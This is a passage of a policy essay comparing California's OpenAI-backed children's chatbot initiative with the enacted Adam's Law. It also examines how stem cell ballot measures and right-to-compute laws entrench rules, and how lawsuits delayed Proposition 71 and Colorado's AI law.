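The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* was filed as a statutory measure, not a constitutional amendment. It would have amended the chapter of the Business and Professions Code that SB 243 created, and the Legislative Analyst's Office calls it a "proposed statutory initiative" in *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026). It therefore needed about 328,000 fewer signatures than a constitutional amendment would have.

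Padilla's concern was still partly justified. Legislators could have changed the measure without another statewide vote, but only by a two-thirds vote in each house and only in ways that furthered its purposes.

### The critics' objections

On February 4, eight representatives of child safety, technology and civic groups wrote to the legislators who chair the committees on privacy and the courts. Their main objection was to the definition of "severe harm," which covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). The measure's central requirement was that companies assess and reduce risks of severe harm, so it would not have applied to the risk that a chatbot would leave a child badly depressed but physically unhurt. Other clauses did address matters such as eating disorders and emotional dependence.

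They also objected to the limits on enforcement. The attorney general could seek at most $1,000 for failing to maintain a required safeguard and $10,000 for a willful violation. Families could still sue under SB 243's older rules, and individually under other state laws, but not for a breach of the new duties. Bennett and colleagues thought the measure appeared to block class actions. The text does not expressly bar them, but it preserves suits by a child or parent acting "in an individual capacity," and a company would surely have argued that this wording excluded group claims.

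Other objections were weaker. The letter said parents were entitled to an alert only if the system determined that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the filed text required only "a material risk" of it. It also said that OpenAI's nonprofit status probably exempted it from the privacy rules, although California and Delaware had by then allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. The letter also criticized an exemption for video game characters that was already in SB 243.

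John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, had a separate complaint about how the sponsors reached their deal. Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out advocates who had worked with Bauer-Kahan on AB 1064. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, Bennett said that a group usually files an extremely strong initiative and then uses it to bargain with legislators. Steyer had made his concessions before any bargaining with legislators began.

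The sponsors put the measure on hold in February after talks with critics, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the campaign and was its only donor. The pause did not satisfy the critics, because petitions could still legally circulate until August. In March a coalition sent OpenAI a letter, signed and publicized by the privacy organization EPIC (2026), asking it to withdraw the measure completely. The signers argued that OpenAI's record should bar it from writing the rules, noting that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers.

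California's other AI initiatives put less pressure on legislators, although they would have gone much further. Alexander Oldham and Poornima Ramarao had filed three between them. CalMatters reports that one would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of models it suspected of posing a catastrophic risk. The other two challenged conversions such as OpenAI's and would have required the converted companies to devote their assets to the public benefit. Such a proposal matters in negotiations only if legislators or companies expect it to qualify. Collecting the minimum number of signatures for a California statute would cost about $2.2 million at the $4 a signature that Missouri's sponsors paid in 2006, before allowing for inflation or invalid signatures.

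### Adam's Law

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks put forward SB 1119, which became Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. The final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed the bill on September 10 with other measures on children's use of the internet, including restrictions on social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

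The table compares the merged initiative, as filed in January, with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Most of the enacted duties begin on July 1, 2027.

| Subject | Merged initiative | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Consumer AI systems that mainly simulate conversation, with exceptions | Companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them |
| Harms to assess | Serious physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, grave invasions of privacy, unlawful discrimination |
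| Timing of risk assessments | Every year | Before each new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Checking age | Company's own estimate, an app store signal or other verification | State's age-signal system, or child protections for everyone |
| Time limits | Parents can set them | One hour a session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them |
| Memory of past chats | Parents can control it | Off by default; looser rule from age 16 |
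| Romantic role-play | Restricted if sexually explicit or harmful to real relationships | Reasonable measures against any romantic interest in a child |
| Child at risk of self-harm | Alert a linked parent to a material risk, with an exception | For an imminent threat, alert a linked parent or offer a direct link to a crisis line |
| Selling children's data | Allowed with a parent's consent | Banned |
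| Outside audits | Every year; full report to the attorney general | Every two years, starting by 2029; summary to the attorney general, full report on request for cause |
| Maximum penalties | $1,000 per violation, $10,000 if willful | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Enforcing the new duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general, other public prosecutors and, for the main protections, injured families |
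| Later changes | Two-thirds of each house | Ordinary majority |

Adam's Law is stricter on most of these points, and its penalties could be much higher. If a company negligently left out a safeguard and 10,000 children used the product, the maximum penalty under Adam's Law would be $50 million. Under the initiative, it would have been $10 million if a court counted each child as a separate violation, or $1,000 if it counted the failure as a single violation.

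The merger removed the right to sue, which later came back in a limited form. A family can recover actual damages if a company breaks the rules on crisis support, default settings, warnings or harmful output. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000.

The initiative would have been tougher on audits. Adam's Law requires them half as often and, until 2032, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Both texts keep the full audit reports confidential. The initiative also had a lower threshold for alerting parents to a child in danger. Adam's Law requires companies to notify a parent, if practicable, once they know that a child has seriously self-harmed because of a chatbot conversation.

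### Whether the threat produced the law

The sponsors can point to wording that the two texts share. Both define a child safety policy as a "public-facing document describing protective measures," and both bar chatbots from soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship." Almost certainly, either legislators or their staff drew on the initiative, or both texts drew on a common source. But Common Sense Media says it wrote the measure, so the overlap does not show how much of the language came from OpenAI.

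Each side's account of the bill's origins flatters that side. Padilla's office says Adam's Law builds on SB 243 and AB 1064, and credits lawmakers, families and safety experts. OpenAI (2026), in its letter asking Newsom to sign the bill, listed its own leadership on the initiative among the efforts the bill built on.

The timing suggests that legislators were not simply acting to avoid a vote. The sponsors shelved the measure in February, and the deadline for qualifying passed on June 25. Legislators gave the bill final approval on August 31, when no children's AI measure could appear on the November ballot. They had also passed AB 1064 the year before without pressure from an initiative. They would very probably have sent Newsom another children's chatbot bill in 2026 whatever Steyer did.

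The second year differed from the first in that OpenAI supported the bill and Newsom signed it, and the initiative may have contributed to both. OpenAI had publicly endorsed age checks, parental controls and independent audits in January, so it could hardly tell legislators a few months later that such rules were unworkable. Newsom, who had worried about cutting teenagers off from AI, also had less reason to veto a bill that OpenAI supported. But the lawsuits and the publicity about Raine's death would have pushed in the same direction, and nobody can separate their effects from the initiative's.

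The merger also changed whom the measure threatened. Steyer's original threatened AI companies with stricter rules than they wanted. The merged version was more of a threat to legislators who wanted strict rules, because voters might have approved a weaker law that could be changed only by a two-thirds vote in each house. That gave those legislators a reason to act first, but this is a weak defense of the initiative, because they would have been acting to keep it from passing.

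The charge that a regulated company was writing its own rules is therefore largely fair for the merged initiative. OpenAI supplied all the money, two organizations settled the text in private, and the merged text dropped a right that the original would have given families. But families could still have brought individual suits like the Raines' under other state laws. Missouri's Amendment 2 was open to a similar charge, since the founders of a research institute paid for a measure protecting its scientists' work.

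The charge has less force against Adam's Law, which went through public hearings and recorded votes, though companies still shaped it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports tense negotiations with OpenAI and quotes the company's spokesperson as saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved." The official digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that the last amendments removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, as well as a provision letting families seek punitive damages. Forlini's source would not identify the most contentious points, so there is no public evidence of which company, if any, obtained these changes.

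Forlini also reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18, which overstates the exemption. A company that bars children avoids most of the duties, but it must still determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. It must also publish a description of how it complies with the age rules.

### OpenAI's change of policy on state laws

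In 2025 OpenAI argued that separate state rules would cause confusion and burden AI companies. Lehane wrote that the company supported "a strong, national approach," in a post that Forlini reads as favoring a federal moratorium on state AI laws. By August 2026 Ann O'Leary, another OpenAI policy executive, was working with the legislators who wrote SB 1119, and the company "strongly" supported the resulting bill.

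OpenAI may have changed its method more than its aim, though Forlini calls this a 180-degree change. A company that wants one set of rules can ask Congress to override the states, or it can help one large state write a law that the others copy. Lehane had already promoted the merged initiative as a model for other states, according to Axios, and O'Leary predicted that Adam's Law would set the standard for young people's safety. The law also accommodated OpenAI's products. OpenAI's letter to Newsom praised the bill for preserving responsible uses of memory and for recognizing that "AI is not social media."

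OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has meanwhile put tens of millions of dollars through Leading the Future to support a federal override of state AI laws. Adam's Law may survive even if that effort succeeds, because Trump's 2025 order suggested exempting state child safety rules.

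## Clauses that bind later legislatures

California's legislators can amend Adam's Law with an ordinary bill. If voters had approved the merged initiative instead, legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house to change it. Entrenching a rule means preventing the legislature from changing it by an ordinary vote. The sponsors of the stem cell measures did this in four ways.

A constitutional right establishes that people may do something and leaves judges to decide which laws infringe it. A non-obstruction clause more specifically forbids state and local government to prevent, restrict or discourage a protected activity. Both protect against legislators who would ban the activity. A supermajority rule lets legislators amend a measure, but only with more votes than a normal bill needs. Committing money in advance, usually through bonds, protects an activity against legislators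 who would refuse to fund it, because it does not need a new appropriation every year.

Voters can still undo any of these clauses. A simple majority of Missourians could repeal Amendment 2, though the campaign would need funding.

### Missouri's four verbs

Amendment 2 added section 38(d) to article III of Missouri's constitution. The section allows any stem cell research that federal law permits, subject to federal requirements and "only the following additional limitations." Those limitations include the cloning ban, the 14-day limit and rules on consent, sale and oversight. The state legislature cannot add to them. Research counts as permitted if no federal law prohibits it, even if no federal money is available, so President Bush's funding limits did not narrow the right. Congress could have ended the right immediately by banning the research.

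The non-obstruction clause, near the end of the text published by the Missouri Secretary of State, bars state and local laws that "prevent, restrict, obstruct, or discourage" permitted research, or that create disincentives for anyone to take part in it or "otherwise associate" with it. The last phrase protects landlords and donors as well as scientists.

"Discourage" is the broadest of the four verbs. A fire code that requires expensive ventilation discourages laboratory work a little. General laws on safety and privacy still apply to stem cell research, but only to the extent that they don't do any of the four forbidden things. Read literally, the clause would exempt a stem cell laboratory from any costly rule that every other laboratory must obey. A court would probably apply it only to laws that singled out the research or seriously burdened it. But the clause doesn't require proof of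 a hostile purpose, and under the amendment judges must interpret all state and local law in favor of the research.

By contrast, officials violate a separate clause on public funds only if they act with a hostile purpose. They may not cut or withhold money meant for something else because the recipient does stem cell work. Legislators could not cancel a university's new nursing building to punish it for its stem cell laboratory, for example. They could cancel the building to save money, so a challenger would have to prove the motive. The clause does not oblige the state to fund stem cell research, and Missouri legislators soon turned to the budget.

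### Michigan's dispute over counting embryos

Michigan's Proposal 2 overturned a 1978 law that banned making new stem cell lines from discarded embryos, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M welcomes passage of Proposal 2* (2008). The amendment has no clause on punitive budget cuts, but it repeats Missouri's four verbs and its ban on disincentives, as the Michigan Legislature's *Human embryo and embryonic stem cell research* (2008) shows. Before the vote, the nonpartisan Citizens Research Council of Michigan called this "unique Constitutional protection" and said its reach would depend on the courts, Inside Higher Ed reported.

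The first serious test came in March 2010, after stricter stem cell bills had failed. Legislators working on the university budget approved a requirement that universities report how many embryos they received and stored. Liz Brater, a Democratic representative, asked whether legislators were trying to "circumvent the will of the voters" (Weber, 2010). Tom George, a Republican senator, challenged anyone to show how a report interfered with research or sent scientists away (Weber, 2010). By September the disagreement was holding up the whole budget for public universities (Pluta, 2010).

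Republicans then won control of the legislature. The new governor, Rick Snyder, was also a Republican but supported the amendment, and he asked legislators to leave stem cells out of the budget. "We need to follow through on what our voters said," he told reporters in Michigan Public's *Snyder pushes back on stem cell rules in budget bills* (2011). The requirement took effect that October anyway. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 388.1874* (2011) lists what each university had to count:

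- embryos and stem cell lines received during the fiscal year
- embryos used for research
- stem cell lines created from those embryos
- donated embryos in storage
- research projects using cells from donated embryos

The University of Michigan did not supply the figures in that form. It sent 50 to 60 pages, mostly press releases, according to Right to Life of Michigan's post *Michigan legislators push U-M to follow the law* (2012). Drug Discovery News' *Michigan university, lawmakers at impasse over hESCs* reported that the university's president, Mary Sue Coleman, maintained that the response was appropriate. In April 2012 Snyder's spokeswoman called the requirement "unenforceable and unconstitutional," according to The Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2012). Her objection may not have rested on Proposal 2, because Michigan's constitution separately gives public universities wide control over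 their affairs. CBS News reported that the two sides later negotiated a reporting rule that a university vice president called "workable," partly because it covered information that was already public.

The university could argue from the text that Proposal 2 subjects stem cell research to laws of "general applicability," and that a rule about stored embryos applies only to stem cell researchers. George had the better practical argument. Proposal 2 allows research only on certain donated embryos, and the state can hardly check that limit if laboratories don't have to report what they have. Missouri's drafters had anticipated this problem, and their amendment requires every institution doing embryonic stem cell research to publish an annual report on the kind of cells used and the purpose of the work, without confidential details. If an institution refuses, the attorney general can get a court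 order but not a fine.

The clause may partly explain why Michigan's legislators demanded numbers rather than new limits on the research. Other constraints also played a part, since Democrats had blocked earlier bills and Snyder could veto budget items. Despite the clause, the conflict was still going on more than three years after the vote.

### How Proposition 71 protected its agency

The sponsors of California's Proposition 71 relied more on protecting research funding from the legislature than on forbidding hostile laws. According to *California Family Bioethics Council v. California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2007), the California Court of Appeal ruling that upheld the measure, a new article of the state constitution declared "a right to conduct stem cell research," including research on cells obtained by SCNT. The article did not list the kinds of law that would infringe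 the right, so it gave judges less guidance than Missouri's clause did.

The money was harder to interfere with. The constitution appropriated the agency's funds continuously and barred the Legislature and the governor from moving them to another purpose. The state could sell up to $350 million of the $3 billion in bonds each year, plus any unused amount from earlier years. It would make no payments on the bonds from the general fund for the first five years, so later legislatures had to cover most of the repayment to investors, whether or not they supported the research.

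Legislators could change nothing in the measure for three years. From November 2007 they could amend the statutory provisions, except those on the bonds, with a 70% vote in each house and the governor's signature, if they published the final text 14 days before each house voted. Seventy percent is 28 of California's 40 senators and 56 of its 80 Assembly members. The more common two-thirds rule requires 27 and 54, so the higher threshold made little difference by itself. It mattered more that amendments had to "enhance the ability of the institute" to advance its grant and loan programs. Even a unanimous legislature could not have weakened the agency without going back to voters.

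Legislators also had little say over who ran CIRM. Four statewide officials, including the governor, appointed 20 of the board's 29 members, and the heads of five University of California campuses appointed five more. The leaders of the two legislative houses appointed one each. The board chose the remaining two, its chair and vice chair, from the statewide officials' nominees. Members served terms of six or eight years. Many seats were reserved for executives of the kinds of universities and research institutes that would apply for grants, although members could not take part in decisions on their own institution's applications.

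CIRM had to award grants in public meetings and commission an annual independent audit, which the state controller reviewed. But legislators lacked their usual leverage over an agency, the threat to cut its next appropriation, because CIRM did not need one.

### The argument for entrenchment

Supporters of these clauses usually argue that researchers and investors need rules that last for years, and that legislatures change hands too often to promise such rules. They also argue that legislators should not reopen a matter voters have already decided.

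Research takes a long time, so a scientist has good reason to avoid a state that might outlaw the work next year. But permanently banning the research would be just as stable as permanently allowing it. Stability is a reason to allow the research only if the research is worth doing, and voters disagreed about that.

Michigan's experience supports the premise that legislatures can change course, since the reporting rule became law soon after control of the legislature changed. Missouri's record is more mixed, because none of the bills to ban the research passed. Supporters of Amendment 2 could reply that the threat of a ban was enough to scare scientists away.

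The appeal to the voters is the weakest of the three premises. Joan Bauer, who negotiated the 2010 university budget for Michigan's House Democrats, told Pluta that the people had made their feelings clear. They had made clear in 2008 that they wanted to allow the research, but they had not voted on whether universities should count their embryos. Michigan's voters also elected the Republican legislature two years later. If the latest vote deserves respect because it is the people's decision, a narrow majority has no obvious right to bind a larger one in a later election. The constitutional amendments partly meet this objection by leaving voters free to change their minds.

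The main objection to entrenchment is that science changes faster than constitutions do. Section 38(d) locked in restrictions as well as permissions, including a ban on taking stem cells from embryos more than 14 days old. For decades many countries treated 14 days as the longest that scientists should grow a human embryo, but in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped treating it as an absolute limit. Missouri's legislators could not relax the state's ban in response. But careful drafting can help a text remain applicable as science changes. The amendment's broad definition of a stem cell, for example, also covered induced pluripotent cells when they arrived.

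Entrenchment also makes mistakes harder to correct. An early wording of the 2007 Missouri proposal contained a flawed chromosome count. Legislators could have fixed that error within weeks if it had been in a statute, but fixing it in the constitution would have taken another statewide election.

California found a way to reduce both problems with Proposition 71. The sponsors entrenched the money and the purpose but left many of the scientific details to people who could update them. CIRM's board could set its own limit on when researchers could take cells from a blastocyst, and revise that limit by regulation. The agency could also fund "other vital research opportunities" besides stem cells. However, this arrangement weakened supervision by elected legislators.

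### The right to compute

Since 2025, several state legislatures have considered a "right to compute," which would let people own and use computers and software, including AI, unless the government has a very strong reason to interfere. The movement grew out of campaigns over cryptography and cryptocurrency, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. Steve Cobb, who worked for an AI start-up and wrote a model policy, was particularly concerned about SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill.

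Montana passed the first such law, the *Right to Compute Act* (SB 212), in April 2025. It requires any restriction on the lawful use of "computational resources" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Judges call this kind of test strict scrutiny and use it for laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech. It puts the burden of proof on the government. Computational resources include hardware, algorithms, networks and machine learning. Restrictions include permits, tests and conditions, so a city that required a license to run a large model would have to justify the requirement.

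The act lists some interests that count as compelling, such as preventing fraud, protecting people from deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centers. It also requires a risk management policy when certain AI systems control critical infrastructure. Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, an earlier draft, would have required operators to be able to switch such systems off. Legislators removed that duty, and the final act lets an operator write the policy after the system is in use.

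Missouri's clause is much stronger than Montana's. Section 38(d) forbids laws that discourage permitted research, however good the state's reasons, while Montana's act allows restrictions that pass the test. Missouri also tied the meaning of "permitted" to federal law, so state legislators could not defeat the right by outlawing the research. Montana protects computing for "lawful purposes" but does not specify whether state or federal law determines what is lawful. If the state made it illegal to train a model above a certain size, it could argue that the act no longer protected such training. A court might well reject that argument because accepting it would make the act meaningless.

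The biggest difference is that Montana's act is an ordinary statute. The next legislature can repeal it, or pass an AI law that conflicts with it and takes precedence. The act therefore restrains cities, counties and state agencies but does not bind later legislatures. It might still influence judges, because it declares that Montana's existing constitutional rights to property and free expression "embody" a right to compute. If a court agreed, its reading of the constitution, rather than the act itself, would bind later legislatures.

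New Hampshire came closer to real entrenchment. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025) describes a proposed constitutional amendment under which the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed." The amendment would have gone to voters in November 2026 and needed approval from two-thirds of them. A House committee opposed it 17 to 0, and the House killed it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6* (2026).

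The amendment had no list of exceptions, and it would have barred "discriminatory rates" that unreasonably burdened the right. In March the House voted 185 to 156 to reject a bill that would have created a separate electricity rate for data centers and other large users, Business NH Magazine reported. If the bill had passed and the amendment had been in force, a data center's owner might have challenged the new rate as unconstitutional.

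Keith Ammon, the Republican who sponsored the amendment, also introduced a statute, HB 1124. According to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), the bill follows Montana's test and its list of compelling interests but does not itself require a risk policy for infrastructure. A House committee backed it 15 to 0, and the House passed it in March. The Senate sent it to interim study on May 14, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and it did not become law. The House had voted to declare a right to compute in a statute two months after refusing to put one in the constitution, though the two votes are not perfectly comparable because different committees handled the measures.

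Bills in other states have made less progress. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), a survey by a group that defends local powers, found that most of these bills draw on a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organization that drafts bills for state legislators. The table's Ohio entry relies on FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. The South Carolina entry relies on the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), and the Virginia entry relies on LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

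| State and measure | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | Statute | Signed April 16, 2025 |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | Constitutional amendment | Failed in the House, January 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Statute | Passed the House; Senate sent it to interim study, May 2026 |
| Ohio HB 392 | Statute | Cleared a House committee in June 2026; no House vote by August |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | Statute | Still in a House committee in March 2026 |
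| Virginia HB 1521 | Statute | Postponed to the next session in February 2026; listed as dead |

Ohio's bill is an unusually clear example of how these statutes limit local decisions while leaving state legislators free to act. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* applies to state agencies and local governments, but its definition of a state agency expressly excludes the Ohio General Assembly. About half of November's local votes on data centers took place in Ohio. Because the bill counts infrastructure as a computational resource, a town that banned data centers would probably have to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Remedying a public nuisance would count as a compelling interest, but a general dislike of data centers would not.

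Supporters defend the laws with arguments similar to those of the stem cell sponsors. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of technology, argue that an explicit right gives courts and future lawmakers a "clear baseline" and gives investors confidence that officials will not change the rules at their discretion. They object to SB 1047 because it based duties on computing power rather than on harm. They concede that its thresholds would have applied only to the largest developers, but fear that later laws would lower those thresholds.

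Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, told Pluribus News that the idea was "deeply out of touch" with public support for regulation. Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* warned that large corporations could benefit most, but Ammon said he wanted to stop three giant companies from controlling the field. A right that covers both a home server and a data center can help both small and large developers, but large ones can better afford to sue over it.

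### Entrenching permission and entrenching restriction

The merged California initiative would have entrenched restrictions on AI companies rather than freedom for them. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains that only voters can change a California initiative unless its text allows otherwise, so the two-thirds rule was looser than the default. The lopsided votes for Adam's Law would easily have met that requirement. It would have mattered in closer votes, where 14 senators could have blocked a change that the other 26 wanted.

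If a state constitution protects an activity, legislators cannot add a safeguard when a new danger appears, whereas if it restricts the activity, they can usually add safeguards but cannot remove one that has become useless. Which limit is worse depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone can reverse it.

Opponents of stem cell research feared the destruction of embryos, and Missourians knew about that harm when they voted. Later discoveries were unlikely to make the research dangerous to people outside the laboratory. A mistaken restriction could delay treatments, which matters greatly to a dying patient, but scientists could continue the work in another state. Binding later legislatures to permit the research was therefore a fairly safe choice for anyone who accepted it.

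AI is a riskier case because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and the worst harms could reach far beyond the laboratory. Constitutions also change slowly. Missouri's sponsors submitted Amendment 2 in October 2005 and waited almost 13 months for a vote. A state that discovered a dangerous gap in its constitution in December 2026 would normally have to wait until the November 2028 general election to fix it, and several generations of models could appear before then.

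An exception for compelling interests would let legislators act sooner and defend the law in court. But they would have to show that the restriction was "demonstrably necessary," which is hard when the danger has not yet injured anyone. They could meet that test more easily for fraud and deepfakes, which already have victims, than for the rare disasters that the frontier laws are meant to prevent.

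Entrenched restrictions would also be hard to update as the technology changes. If voters had put the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations into a constitution, legislators could have written an additional rule for a dangerous distilled model below it, but they could not have exempted a harmless model above it. SB 53's yearly review of its definitions would be of little use if only voters could act on the results.

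A mistaken restriction on AI would probably be easier to repeal than a mistaken permission. Companies burdened by the restriction would have the money to collect signatures and campaign for a new vote. People harmed by an entrenched permission would more likely be scattered and would have to find a donor. This is a reason to be more cautious about constitutional rights to compute than about constitutional duties for AI companies. It assumes that opponents of a restriction would be better funded, as they usually are when an industry is the target.

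A state that wants stable but not permanent rules could entrench them for a fixed period. Proposition 71's funding worked similarly. Its bonds protected CIRM from annual budget fights, but the money eventually ran out, and supporters had to ask voters for more in 2020. A right to compute could expire after three or four years unless voters renewed it. Montana's act and the New Hampshire and Ohio proposals have no expiration date.

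## Lawsuits as a means of delay

Proposition 71 protected CIRM's funding from California's legislators, but opponents could still sue. They did so in 2005, and although they lost at every stage, the state sold none of the voter-approved bonds until the case ended in May 2007.

A lawsuit can gain a plaintiff a delay as well as a favorable judgment. The length of the delay depends on what everyone else does while the case is pending, so a plaintiff with a weak legal case may still gain a long one.

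### The case against Proposition 71

Two anti-tax organizations, People's Advocate and the National Tax Limitation Foundation, sued in Alameda County on April 6, 2005. The Life Legal Defense Foundation, an anti-abortion group, represented them. The California Family Bioethics Council filed its own suit that July, after a state committee had authorized the $3 billion in bonds. The Alameda court combined the two cases. All the plaintiffs said they did not want to argue about the merits of stem cell research.

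California's constitution forbids the state to fund any body outside its "exclusive management and control," and the plaintiffs' main claim was that CIRM's board was really a private body. They also argued that the board had built-in conflicts of interest, because many members worked for institutions that would apply for its grants. The Council added that the official ballot materials had hidden the measure's scope and cost from voters, and that the measure covered more than one subject, which California does not allow.

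Judge Bonnie Sabraw rejected every claim on April 21, 2006. California judges must uphold an initiative unless it is "clearly, positively, and unmistakably" unconstitutional, so the plaintiffs were always unlikely to win. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told the Los Angeles Times that he had thought the cases "very weak to begin with" (*Judge Upholds Stem Cell Initiative*).

The California Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with Sabraw on February 26, 2007. It held that the state had enough control over CIRM and that the board's conflict-of-interest rules were lawful. It also found that the ballot analysis had not misled anyone, because the analysis described savings to the state only as possibilities. The plaintiffs had also wanted to use correspondence among University of California employees as evidence of conflicts. The judges thought it showed staff sometimes working to advance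 both CIRM's interests and the university's, while staying alert to possible conflicts. A critic of the board might have found that less reassuring, but the judges were deciding only whether the arrangement was lawful.

On May 16 the state Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to California Healthline's *Judges Give Green Light to California Stem Cell Institute* (2007). Lawyers on both sides said the plaintiffs could not take their claims to federal court, because the claims concerned state law.

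### How a losing case stopped the bonds

The litigation delayed California's bond sales even though no judge ordered the state to stop them. Investors want to be sure that a state has legal authority to repay them, and a ruling against Proposition 71 would have removed that authority. Lawyers normally certify that a bond is valid before a state sells it, and they could hardly do so while a court was considering that question. The Council had raised the question directly, using a procedure that lets any interested person ask a court to rule on the validity of public debt. The procedure eventually helped the state, because a final judgment in such a case binds everyone, including people who took no part in it.

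CIRM survived on loans. Proposition 71 supplied $3 million to start the agency. In April 2006 the state began selling bond anticipation notes, which it would repay from later bond sales. Buyers would get their money back only if the state won the case and then issued the bonds. A buyer who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing everything would have needed a return of about 11% to break even on average. The buyers were individuals and philanthropic foundations, some of whom probably regarded the notes as close to a donation.

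The notes raised $45 million. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger authorized a further $150 million loan from the state's general fund in the summer of 2006, after Sabraw's ruling. With this money, CIRM approved 72 grants for embryonic stem cell research in February 2007, totaling nearly $45 million, according to its *California Stem Cell Project Prevails* (2007).

The loans came to $198 million. Proposition 71 was meant to provide an average of $295 million a year, so CIRM had about a third of the $590 million its sponsors had planned for two years. The lawsuit did not cause the whole shortfall, since a new agency has to hire staff and write rules before it can spend at full speed. John Simpson of the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights saw a "silver lining" in the extra time to settle questions such as the state's rights to discoveries.

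### What the delay was worth

Dana Cody, who directed the Life Legal Defense Foundation, said after the trial ruling that her side had already met some of its aims. Slack's *California stem cell program is legal* quotes her as saying that for a year and a half, "no California tax money has been spent on embryonic stem ..." This was a fair description in April 2006, but Schwarzenegger's loan soon provided tax money for the research.

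Scientists saw the same months as a loss. Oswald Steward, a stem cell researcher who sat on CIRM's board, said CIRM would one day have to face the families of the last people to die of ALS before a cure arrived. His argument assumes that the research will produce a cure, in which case a delay could mean that some patients die who would otherwise have received it in time.

The lawsuit delayed CIRM's spending but did not reduce it, since the agency kept its full $3 billion. Whether opponents gained much therefore depends on how they valued delay. Suppose they had a 5% chance of stopping a ten-year program. On average, that chance was worth as much to them as canceling half a year of the program. A two-year pause would be worth twice as much, even if they valued a year of delay at only half a canceled year.

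Circumstances can also change during a delay. Scientists announced human induced pluripotent stem cells in November 2007, six months after the case ended. If the case had lasted slightly longer, opponents could have argued, before the state had sold any bonds, that CIRM should spend the money on a method that destroyed no embryos.

### Sherley v. Sebelius

A federal lawsuit stopped funding in a different way. In 2009 James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, sued to block President Obama's policy on embryonic stem cells. They complained that the policy would bring them more competition for NIH grants. They argued that the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, the rider against funding research that destroys embryos, also barred NIH from paying for work on existing embryonic stem cell lines.

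Royce Lamberth, a federal trial judge in Washington, found that the plaintiffs would probably win and ordered NIH to stop funding embryonic stem cell research on August 23, 2010. Since 1999, officials had distinguished between deriving a stem cell line and using one, but Lamberth considered both to be parts of the same research. NIH stopped making new awards, but scientists who already had their money could keep spending it.

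An appeals court suspended the order 17 days later. In April 2011 it overturned the order 2–1, holding that the rider was ambiguous and that NIH had read it reasonably. Lamberth then ruled for the government, the appeals court affirmed in 2012, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2013.

Sherley and Deisher had the stronger legal case, since a trial judge and one appeals judge accepted their reading of the rider. But they interrupted funding for only 17 days, while the California plaintiffs held up the bonds for two years without winning a ruling. Congress had already appropriated NIH's money, so the agency could resume its grants as soon as the appeals court let it. California had to borrow from investors, and it could not sell them bonds until the last appeal was over. Still, federally funded researchers spent more than two years after the interruption not knowing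 whether a later ruling would cut them off again.

### Colorado's doubts about its own AI law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, but it has never taken effect. It would have required companies that develop or use AI for decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." Companies that used such systems would also have had to adopt risk policies and assess the systems' likely effects. Each violation could have cost $20,000.

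State leaders wanted to change the law almost immediately. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the later lawsuit, lists their objections as evidence that the law was flawed:

- In May 2024 Polis signed the bill but expressed "reservations" about its effect on the industry.
- In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, announced that they wanted to revise it.
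- In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several other officials asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027.
- In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic," and Polis summoned a special session partly to fix it.

Legislators could not agree on a fix in that session. They only moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

### xAI's lawsuit

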